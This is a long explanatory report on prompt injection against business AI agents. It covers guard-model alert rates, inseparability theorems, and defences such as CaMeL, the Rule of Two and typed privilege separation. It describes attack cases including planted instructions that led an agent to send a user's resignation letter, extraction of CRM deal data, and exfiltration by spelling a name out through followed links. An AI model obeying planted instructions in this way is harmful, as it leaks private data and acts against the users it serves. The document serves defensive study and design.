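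OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in sales, messaging, email and project-management software. The test measured whether the agent causes harm when its instructions are ambiguous, its permissions are complicated and several records look alike, rather than how well it resists an attacker. Every task could be completed safely, but GPT-6 Astra still disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

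OpenAI then gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 8.8% but left GPT-6 Astra's essentially unchanged, at 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made these cases difficult, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. They still suggest that an agent may send the wrong customer's data to someone even when nobody has planted an instruction, an error that an injection test would miss.

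ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed are still the most direct evidence about CRM agents, but they show only that an attack can work, not how often. To run a useful test, the scheduling firm would put attacks in the comments box, use requests that its representatives actually make, and give the agent the same tools and permissions it has in daily work. It would let the attacker revise the attack after each failure. It would count the deal sizes that left the company and the honest leads that the agent failed to answer properly.

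### Guard models, and why most alerts are false

A firm can add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens messages or actions for attacks and policy violations. The guard doesn't carry out the task, so an attacker's text has less chance to redirect it. Rahman and Kim found that a simple detector flagged all of their reworded attacks and no harmless pages, even though GPT-4o followed the instructions in many of those attacks when it was doing the task. Models apparently recognise injections more easily when detection is their only task.

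In December 2026, Salesforce described A2X Guard, a guard for its own customers, in *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026). It sits between a company's systems and the agents that customers or other businesses send to deal with the company. It reads each incoming message and any tool calls, along with the conversation so far and the company's policies in ordinary English. It scores the message for 17 kinds of risk in one pass. The company's thresholds then determine whether the software passes the message on, holds it for a person or blocks it.

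Because the guard reads the policies, it comes closer to judging whether a request is authorized than a classifier that looks for suspicious phrases. One retailer might allow refunds of $500 without approval and another only $50, so the same request can be legitimate at the first and a violation at the second. Reading the whole conversation helps the guard deal with attackers who raise their demands gradually. Joseph and colleagues say the guard should also catch "smuggled instructions", where a customer's agent reads a command planted in an email or review and passes it on as the customer's own wish.

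A test of A2X Guard used 391 conversations between agents in retail, travel, finance and insurance, with 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. A2X Guard caught 75% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 2.3% of harmless messages. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model given the same job, caught 79% but flagged about a third of the harmless messages. It also took around 800 milliseconds per message, compared with 68 for the medium version of A2X Guard.

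Four open guard models in the comparison each scored 16 or lower on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alerts that are correct. A2X Guard scored 73.5. The open models were at a disadvantage because their developers mostly built them to check a single prompt or answer against a fixed list of harms.

Most forms are harmless, so even a guard with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% has many more chances to raise a false alarm than a real one. Suppose the scheduling firm receives 10,000 forms, 10 of them hostile, and a guard performs as well on forms as A2X Guard did on conversations.

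| | Hostile forms | Harmless forms |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | 10 × 75% = 7.5 | 9,990 × 2.3% ≈ 230 |
| Let through | 2.5 | about 9,760 |

The guard raises about 237 alerts, and 7.5 of them are real, or roughly 3%. In general, if h is the share of forms that are hostile, c the share of hostile forms the guard catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = (c × h) ÷ (c × h + f × (1 − h))

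The same guard looked far more accurate in Salesforce's test because violations were common there. Its F1 score and catch rate together imply that roughly 72% of its alerts were correct. That figure falls to 3% when the same guard is used where attacks are rare. If attackers began a campaign against the firm and 100 of the 10,000 forms were hostile, about a quarter of the alerts would be correct.

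A2X Guard could be worth having even though 97% of its alerts are false. An employee who spends a minute on each alert can check all 237 in about four hours, while reading every form would take weeks. GPT-6 Luna's rates would produce about 3,300 alerts, of which only about one in 400 would be real, and the employee would probably stop checking them. Automatically blocking every flagged form would be worse than having an employee check the alerts, whichever guard the firm used. Even with A2X Guard, the firm would turn away some 230 possible customers to stop seven or eight attacks. For half of A2X Guard's alerts to be real without it catching fewer attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.075%, one-thirtieth of its present level.

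The forms of attack that get through are the more serious problem. If a guard misses a quarter of attacks, an attacker who makes four independent attempts has a 68% chance of getting at least one past it. The agent may still refuse. If the guard and the agent failed independently, and the agent obeyed 0.21% of attacks, only about 0.05% of attacks would beat both. But their failures may not be independent, because a request that sounds ordinary to the agent may also look ordinary to the guard. Two of the internal detectors that Gupta and Tembey tested had a similar weakness.

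A2X Guard's figures may not carry over to a web form. Its test covered conversations between agents, which gave the guard earlier messages to compare, while a quote form is a single message from a stranger. The 75% also covers many kinds of violation, including false statements and straying from the task, so the rate for injections alone could be higher or lower. Salesforce was testing its own product. The guard hadn't seen the test conversations before, but there is no sign that they included an attacker who kept revising messages to get past it.

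### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence about real attacks than about researchers' tests. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. This shows intent and some investment, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the tools to steal anything.

According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If the figure is right, some companies have had such breaches, but it doesn't identify them or show whether the attackers used a form, an email or a chat window. No public account so far names a company that lost CRM records through prompt injection.

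Researchers' demonstrations are much easier to find. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents over about ten days in July. One team, at Manifold Security, showed that a malicious browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. The extension faked a mouse click, and Anthropic's software didn't check whether the click was real. The attack worked without manipulating the model, so no prompt injection benchmark would have caught it.

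The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that attackers still find it easier to steal passwords, or that companies don't notice the thefts. An agent that obeys a planted request uses its normal tools and permissions, so the record of its actions looks like ordinary work. TechRepublic points out that the success rates in system cards are not the probability of a breach. To estimate that probability, a firm would also need to know how many attackers will try, how persistent they will be and what the agent can reach.

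The 10 hostile forms in 10,000 were only an assumption, but the firm can at least estimate the past rate from the leads in its database. If employees read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and found no planted instructions, the firm could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of its past leads was hostile, though next month's leads could be quite different.

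## Arguments that perfect separation is impossible

In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections still succeed against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time. Further training may well lower that figure, but two papers from 2026 argue that some failures will remain however good the training gets. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, base this claim on how models process text, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base it on what anyone, human or machine, could know from the text alone.

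### What the inseparability theorem states

Pant and colleagues define a property they call semantic-faithful control. It covers only an agent's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, where to route a request and what to write to memory. If two outside texts have the same relevant meaning, the agent must make these decisions in the same way for both. With s for the trusted text, and u and u′ for two versions of the outside text:

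if u and u′ mean the same, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

Here control(s, u) is the probability the model gives to each possible control decision. The agent may still treat different requests differently, for example by booking a call and refusing to share deal sizes. But it can't refuse a visitor's plain-English request for deal sizes and then grant the same request encoded in base64.

The theorem has three premises:

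- Outside text enters the computation that produces the control decisions.
- The model can work out where a text came from only by using representations that trusted and outside text share.
- A request has infinitely many equivalent wordings, or at least a vast number, and the model treats them alike only because of finite training, not because its architecture forces it to.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect semantic-faithful control for every input. As a corollary, they conclude that no such mechanism can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

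The corollary doesn't follow directly, because semantic-faithful control is about consistency, and proving that a model can't be perfectly consistent doesn't by itself prove that someone can hijack it. An agent that emailed out the deal sizes however the visitor phrased the request would satisfy the property perfectly. The same agent would violate it without leaking anything if it ignored one wording and passed another to a human for review.

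### Recovering where text came from

The premise about origin rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose a classifier sees one representation, which is equally likely to come from trusted or outside text, and has to guess which. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of representations. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Even the best classifier makes some errors unless the distance is 1. At a distance of 0.98, it is wrong 1% of the time.

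At the model's input, the embeddings of single words in instructions and data overlap, because an ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

But a model's tool calls depend on more than single words. By the later layers, a token's representation also reflects the text before it, including role markers. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the groups overlap in these layers. Their reason is that a model with completely separate groups couldn't process outside text in the same space as instructions.

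That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model describes each token with 4,096 numbers, and one of them is always 1 for trusted text and −1 for outside text. That number separates the two groups with zero error, even if the other 4,095 overlap completely, so the model can still use nearly everything it knows about language on both.

Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B don't settle whether perfect separation is impossible. A measure of the distance between a group of 300 system prompts and a group of 300 user messages rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. This suggests that the model partly separates the groups and then loses some of the separation. But groups can be close together without overlapping, and these groups contained different texts, so some of the distance may come from their subject matter.

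### Role labels and separate embeddings

Role labels are an obvious candidate for the number that is always 1 or −1. Pant and colleagues reject them because the markers are tokens like any others, so an attacker could type them into a form. An attacker can do this with XML tags and in carelessly built software. But as *ResumeShield* (2026) notes, structured queries reserve their delimiters for the system's designer, and StruQ's front end deletes any copies from the data, so a visitor can't forge them.

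The visitor can still imitate a marker's effect. In the role-probe experiments, text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even under a tool label. So a model may not rely on information about where text came from, even when that information is present and the attacker can't change it. This result reflects how today's models learned to read, and it doesn't prove that no model could learn to rely on that information.

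Pant and colleagues accept that their theorem would not apply to a tag that attackers couldn't write and every layer preserved. They name ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, as an early example. But ASIDE probably doesn't meet their condition, because it applies the rotation once, before the first layer, and nothing forces the later layers to keep it. Models with ASIDE also still followed many of SEP's planted requests, so even if the theorem doesn't apply to it, ASIDE doesn't solve the problem.

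The theorem also doesn't apply to models that process trusted and outside text in separate encoders, models whose attention can't carry outside text into control decisions, or agents whose tool calls need approval from a separate policy engine. Most CRM agents run on ordinary models, so the theorem is meant to cover them. But it doesn't cover a complete product in which other software makes the final decision on each tool call.

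### Influence on a decision

The premise that outside text enters the control computation is the easiest to accept. Attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens, computes a weighted sum:

new activations = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over outside tokens

An agent can't answer a sales lead unless the model gives some weight to the tokens in the lead's message. However small that weight is, those tokens become part of the sum the model uses to choose its next action.

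This shows influence, which is much weaker than control. The visitor's request for a call on Tuesday should influence the agent, because otherwise it would check the wrong day in the calendar. The difference is also visible in Pant and colleagues' own experiment, which tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused the harmful request every time. The injected text did change the length and framing of some answers, which the researchers take as evidence that it reached the control path. They concede that these changes don't violate semantic-faithful control, because the models still refused.

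### Endless rewordings

If each word in a twenty-word sentence has one acceptable synonym, the sentence has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. Translation, odd spellings and encodings add many more. A context window has a limited length, so the number of possible texts is finite, but nobody could test them all. Good behaviour on the wordings in the training data therefore doesn't prove good behaviour on the rest.

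The proof then shows that training does not certify what the model will do with a particular wording outside the training data. That doesn't establish the proof's conclusion that the model *fails* on that wording. A pocket calculator may add every possible sum correctly even though nobody has tested them all, and an engineer could prove that it does by examining its circuits. No one can yet do that for a large language model, but the theorem doesn't show that no one ever will.

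An agent that refused every tool call, whatever it read, would also be a trivial exception, because it would satisfy semantic-faithful control perfectly and the three premises don't rule it out. Pant and colleagues have an assumption that would exclude such an agent, but they state that the main theorem doesn't use it.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this exception explicitly. It studies wrappers, software that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it. A wrapper could make every output safe by replacing all prompts with the same harmless one, but this would make the model useless. The paper's theorem therefore covers only wrappers that leave safe prompts unchanged, and it shows that no such wrapper can both give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every output safe.

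Suppose each prompt has a risk score between 0 and 1 and is safe if it scores below 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49 and 0.4999. Since it can't make a sudden jump, it must also leave a prompt at 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe. A computer has checked the proof. But the basic result guarantees only this one borderline failure, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions about how steeply the risk rises to prove that the wrapper fails on a whole region of unsafe prompts. They also exclude retrained models, checks on outputs, human review and filters that simply reject a prompt, so their theorem doesn't cover a guard that holds back a suspicious web form.

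### No lower limit on the failure rate

At most, Pant and colleagues' main theorem rules out a guarantee that an agent will never fail. It does not give a failure rate, so it is consistent with an agent that fails once in a thousand attacks or once in a trillion.

Pant and colleagues do give one quantitative bound, which applies the earlier formula for guessing a text's origin to whole sequences and to an attacker who picks the most misleading ones. It limits how well a classifier can tell trusted text from outside text, which is different from the attack success rate. A model might mistake a stranger's sentence for the representative's and still decline to send deal sizes to an unknown address. It might also identify the source correctly and obey anyway, as some models in the probe experiments did. Pant and colleagues expect attackers with more resources to push the classifier towards random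 guessing, but they don't prove this.

So the scheduling firm can't use the theorem to decide whether to worry about GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%. The objections still leave a more modest conclusion, that no finite set of tests can certify an ordinary model against every wording. Test results alone therefore can't justify a vendor's promise of perfection.

### Two emails the agent can't tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, and for a human employee. It doesn't depend on embeddings or attention.

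Suppose the scheduling firm gets an email from Dana, the contact at one of its customers. She writes from a new address because her company has changed its name, and asks for a copy of the current contract and its price before Thursday's renewal call. The agent should send them if the email is genuine. But an impostor who knows about the renewal could write the same email, and in that case the agent should send nothing.

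The formal version has these premises:

- Some of the email's claims remain unverified when the agent has to act.
- An attacker can produce the same evidence that a genuine request would.
- Sending the data is right in one case and wrong in the other.

An agent can base its choice only on what it observes. Since it observes the same thing both times, it sends the contract with the same probability, p, both times. Therefore:

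chance of sending to the impostor + chance of refusing the real Dana = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two chances must be 50% or more. A smarter model can't improve on this, because the email contains no further evidence. Tightening the rules doesn't help either. If the deployer forbids the agent to send contracts to new addresses, the agent will refuse Dana as well as the impostor.

The two chances always add up to 1, but the harm varies. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 emails like this, 10 of them from impostors.

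| Chance that the agent sends the contract | Contracts sent to impostors, on average | Real customers turned away, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 495 |
| 10% | 1 | 891 |
| 0% | 0 | 990 |

The firm might reasonably accept the first row if contracts contain little that a rival could use, but it would prefer the last row if they contain bank details. The theorem proves there is a tradeoff, and the firm still has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

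### Ways out of the dilemma

The premises may not hold in every case. An attacker needs to know enough to imitate Dana exactly. If the attacker gets the renewal date wrong, the email no longer matches one Dana would send, and a careful agent could catch the difference. The argument also covers only two options, sending the contract as requested and not sending it. The agent could instead send it to the address already on file, or ask Dana's account manager to phone her. Both are reasonable whether or not the email is genuine, although they take longer, and the first doesn't help if nobody reads the old address any more.

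Checking identity outside the email removes the ambiguity more directly. If Dana has to sign in to a customer portal before asking for her contract, the firm's software records whether she did. An impostor without her password can't sign in, so the evidence differs and the theorem no longer applies to the pair. The result of the check must reach the agent by a route the customer can't write to, because anyone can claim in an email to have passed verification.

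Even when a request passes an identity check, it may not be safe to follow. Dana may have left her job last week, someone may have stolen her password, or she may really be Dana but want a document that only her finance director is entitled to see. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts it, authentication establishes origin "rather than safety or correctness". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise argue that each way of verifying claims works for only some claims, and that an attacker can keep inventing new contexts.

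Their appendix shows only what follows *if* two such situations look identical to the agent, and it states that such a pair need not exist in every deployment. They predict, plausibly, that these pairs will become more common as agents act with less supervision.

The argument does not apply to the running example. A visitor to a public website is never entitled to other customers' deal sizes, so the firm can refuse every such request without blocking a legitimate one. When an agent grants this kind of request, as Agentforce did in SalesBleed, the failure is avoidable.

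### SQL injection and the fix that doesn't carry over

The name "prompt injection" can lead people to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark followed by a command can get the database to run it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it:

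SELECT status FROM leads WHERE name = ?

The database works out the structure of the query before it receives the visitor's text, then treats the text as a value to look up. If the visitor types a command as their name, the database searches for a lead with that name and finds none. This holds for any text, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on December 8, 2025, David C, a technical director there, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so a program can enforce the difference between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his view, training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add this distinction to a technology that doesn't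 make it. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query may therefore build systems that would be safe only if one were invented.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf, when they don't have those privileges themselves. In the example, the agent can read deal sizes and the visitor can't, so the visitor tries to get the agent to reveal them. Programmers can usually repair a classic confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

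Pant and colleagues make a similar comparison but are more hopeful. They liken prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data from its memory as code. Hardware that blocks the execution of data helped contain that problem after roughly three decades of work, and they think a changed model architecture could do something similar. David C counts buffer overflows among the problems that prompt injection only appears to resemble. They disagree about whether anyone can build a useful model that enforces the boundary between instructions and data, and neither side has proved its case.

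Even a perfect equivalent of parameterised queries wouldn't stop false statements such as the fake bank details, since those queries only keep a database from running the statements as commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, makes the same point about agents. Unlike databases, agents also sometimes need to take directions from what they read.

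### People are deceived too

Companies already give authority to employees whom strangers can fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends thinking about agents the same way. A human support worker can issue refunds, and some customers will lie to get one. The employer expects this, so it sets rules for the worker and has its software cap the size of refunds. OpenAI argues that the most effective real attacks on agents now look like this kind of deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that resembled an ordinary work email about a restructuring, and it worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

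Comparing the agent to a human representative answers part of the argument that perfect separation is impossible. A representative who received Dana's email would face the same tradeoff, and companies still employ representatives. People also use the same brain to process their manager's orders and a stranger's requests, but they seldom confuse the two.

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that current models are far more gullible than people. A drive-through worker won't hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who orders a burger and then asks for them. Workers have instincts about what is normal, experience of whom to trust, and training in procedures. They also stop when something feels wrong, and can ask the boss. These defences sometimes fail badly, as when a man phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer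 and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

A test that OpenAI described in December 2025 supports that judgement. OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user asked the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO, a mistake a human assistant would be very unlikely to make.

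The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison misleading, arguing that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness. This objection is right about crude attacks like the one on the inbox, but less convincing about a false invoice or a forged approval, which could fool a person and a model for much the same reason.

For a firm, the bigger difference between an employee and an agent may be scale. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, and an employee who has seen nine strange requests will be wary of the tenth. Thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, so an attacker can test attacks in private and then use the ones that work on all of them. An agent that handles each lead in a new session also has no record of the nine failed attempts. Limits adequate for one support worker could therefore be too generous for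 an agent.

### What developers and security researchers expect

Public statements on whether prompt injection can be solved vary in strength, and some are about perfect security. David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams. OpenAI added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging, but it was optimistic about reducing the real-world risk. Its goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, which is a high standard but not a perfect one. In March 2026 it went further, saying it expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human.

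*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from May 2026, is more pessimistic about defences inside the model and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade them. The support for this is a long record of broken defences rather than a proof.

Others say only that nobody has solved the problem yet. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, called it an unsolved architectural problem because models process everything as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable way to enforce different privileges within it (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). He advised companies to contain the damage until models and the software around them can enforce such a separation, so he did not rule out a solution. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the same month,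 concludes that today's delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary" and treats stronger separation as a direction for research.

Schneier on Security's article calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but a few sentences later it says we don't know whether anyone can build a model that takes commands and outside text through the same channel and is immune. The second statement fits the evidence better because the proofs have gaps.

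Sellers of agent software have begun to concede that they cannot stop every injection in practice. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," Mick McNeil, the chief executive of Deliverance AI, told Constantin (2026) in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it.

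## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

A firm that can't stop every injection can still limit what a successful one can do. Security engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic example, an incident with a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

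The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to indicate which it was using. Blocking the billing file by name wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. He recommended capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file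 wouldn't have one for it.

Like the compiler, the scheduling firm's agent has authority from one party, the sales representative, and receives a request from another, the visitor. Under Hardy's scheme, the agent would handle that request with only the visitor's authority, which doesn't extend to any deals. To apply this, the firm needs to know whose request led to each tool call. A language model doesn't keep a reliable record of that, so the more ambitious defences use ordinary software to record it.

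### Three conditions for data theft

A simpler approach is to look at what the agent can access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

One connection can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish the result in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). A list of leads in a CRM similarly contains strangers' comments and other people's email addresses, so an agent that reads it already meets two of the conditions.

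An agent can leak data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text, and has a way to send data out. Willison thinks the last of these is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which he reviews in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, was released in June 2026 and uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, and the mode turns off some functions. OpenAI's security chief said it wasn't meant for everyone, but called the tradeoff worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

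Restrictions on an agent's tools can easily miss a route by which data can leak. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

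Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes that send no data outside the company, such as an agent marking a rival's lead as closed.

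| What the scheduling firm removes | What the agent can still do | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Work on records that employees wrote, and email customers | The agent can't read new leads, or account fields copied from them |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Read a lead and send a standard reply with list prices | The agent can't use the customer's history |
| Changes and outgoing messages | Read leads and deals, and show the representative an answer | The representative has to update records and send every reply |

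If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences. An agent that can't send or change anything can still give the representative a false summary.

### The lead record in CaMeL

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, instead tracks individual pieces of data. An agent using CaMeL can read a stranger's message, use private records and send email within one task, as long as no data goes where it isn't allowed.

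It extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL adds to this. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. For the sales representative's request to draft a reply to the newest lead, it might write:

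```
lead = get_newest_lead()
wants = ask_reader("How many users, and which day for a call?", lead)
price = get_list_price(wants.users)
slot = get_free_slot(wants.day)
reply = ask_reader("Write a reply offering this price and time", lead, price, slot)
save_draft(to=lead.email, body=reply)
```

Here "ask_reader" calls the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. The privileged model finishes the program before anyone opens the lead, so the program is based on a guess that the visitor wants a price and a call.

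The interpreter also tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which record who may see it. A value made from others depends on all of their tags, so the reply is marked as coming partly from the visitor. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and its inputs' tags, then allows or denies the call.

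This stops the request for other customers' deal sizes, however cleverly the visitor words it. The quarantined model may obey the visitor, but it has no tool for looking up deals, and the program never gives it deal data. The privileged model never reads the visitor's sentence, so the sentence can't make it add a query.

Separating the two models isn't always enough. Suppose the representative asks for a reply that considers what similar customers pay. The program then has a good reason to fetch deal sizes, and the visitor's sentence might lead the quarantined model to copy them into the reply. The reader tags on those figures list the sales team but not the visitor, so a policy can block them from being included in a message to the visitor.

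False values are harder to stop. In DeepMind's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can change the address. The program then runs as written but sends the document to the wrong person, unless a policy allows only known recipients or requires the assistant to check new ones with the user.

Such a policy would be a nuisance for the scheduling firm, because every new lead has an unknown address. The firm might instead allow unknown recipients when a message contains only public information. But a visitor could then get the quarantined model to write that the first year is free, and the policy would allow the message because it reveals nothing private. The visitor could also try to get a bulk price by claiming to need 400 licences. For the email with fake bank details, CaMeL would help only if someone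 had written a policy requiring account numbers to come from the firm's own supplier records.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a similar weakness when it applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Fake cookie banners still misled the agent. Two other models, added as an extra check, had difficulty telling fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks.

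### What CaMeL costs

DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Two later teams ran CaMeL while testing their own systems. Both confirmed the security result but found that CaMeL left many tasks unfinished. The figures in this table come from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026).

| Model and test | Attack success, undefended | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL |
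|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 15.5% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-max, MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-max, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |

In the other comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97.

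Two separate teams found that CaMeL left more than half of ordinary tasks unfinished, but both had a rival system to promote and little reason to tune CaMeL to do its best. SecureClaw also connected DeepMind's released code to the test through an adapter, which may have kept CaMeL from finishing some tasks. Even so, the results are strong enough that a firm should try CaMeL on its own work before relying on it. On a subset of AgentDojo, CaMeL also took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent.

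The protection is weaker against the attacks in the lower two rows. MCPTox puts malicious instructions in tool descriptions, which CaMeL's privileged model treats as trusted, so a firm that connects an unknown vendor's tool would be exposed. AgentLAB spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Some of these attacks plant false options among the genuine ones, which is the false-value problem again.

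### Letting only numbers and choices through

CaMeL's privileged model can't read anything the visitor wrote, even when it needs the information to decide what to do next. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this restriction. Its quarantined model can pass the acting model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, but not free text.

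For the lead, the quarantined model might pass on "40" for the number of users, "Tuesday" from a list of weekdays, and "quote" from a list of topics. The acting model can plan its reply around those values. The sentence about deal sizes doesn't fit any field. The designer could also add a yes-or-no field for unusual requests, so the representative learns that the visitor tried something odd. Software can copy the visitor's name into the reply without the acting model reading it.

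The protection comes from the data types, because a value that must be a weekday cannot contain a command. A long enough list of numbers could spell out a message, so Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists.

They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version.

| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Restricted types | Task completion, ordinary | Restricted types |
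|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The shopping agent needed only two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, and the scheduling agent needed only a list of times. Both did their jobs as well as before. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, because bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into numbers and categories. Booking a call with a lead is much like scheduling a meeting, while handling a long customer complaint is more like working from a bug report.

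Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop deception. A reviewer can still praise a bad product, and a visitor can still ask for 400 licences. The choice of fields therefore matters. If a designer adds a yes-or-no field called "manager approved the discount" and the quarantined model fills it in from a customer's email, a forged approval in that email reaches the acting model as a plain "yes", with no sign that it was forged. Approval should come from the firm's own records.

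### Successors in 2026

Many companies now have one agent hand work to another, and this can undo CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database and one that sent messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

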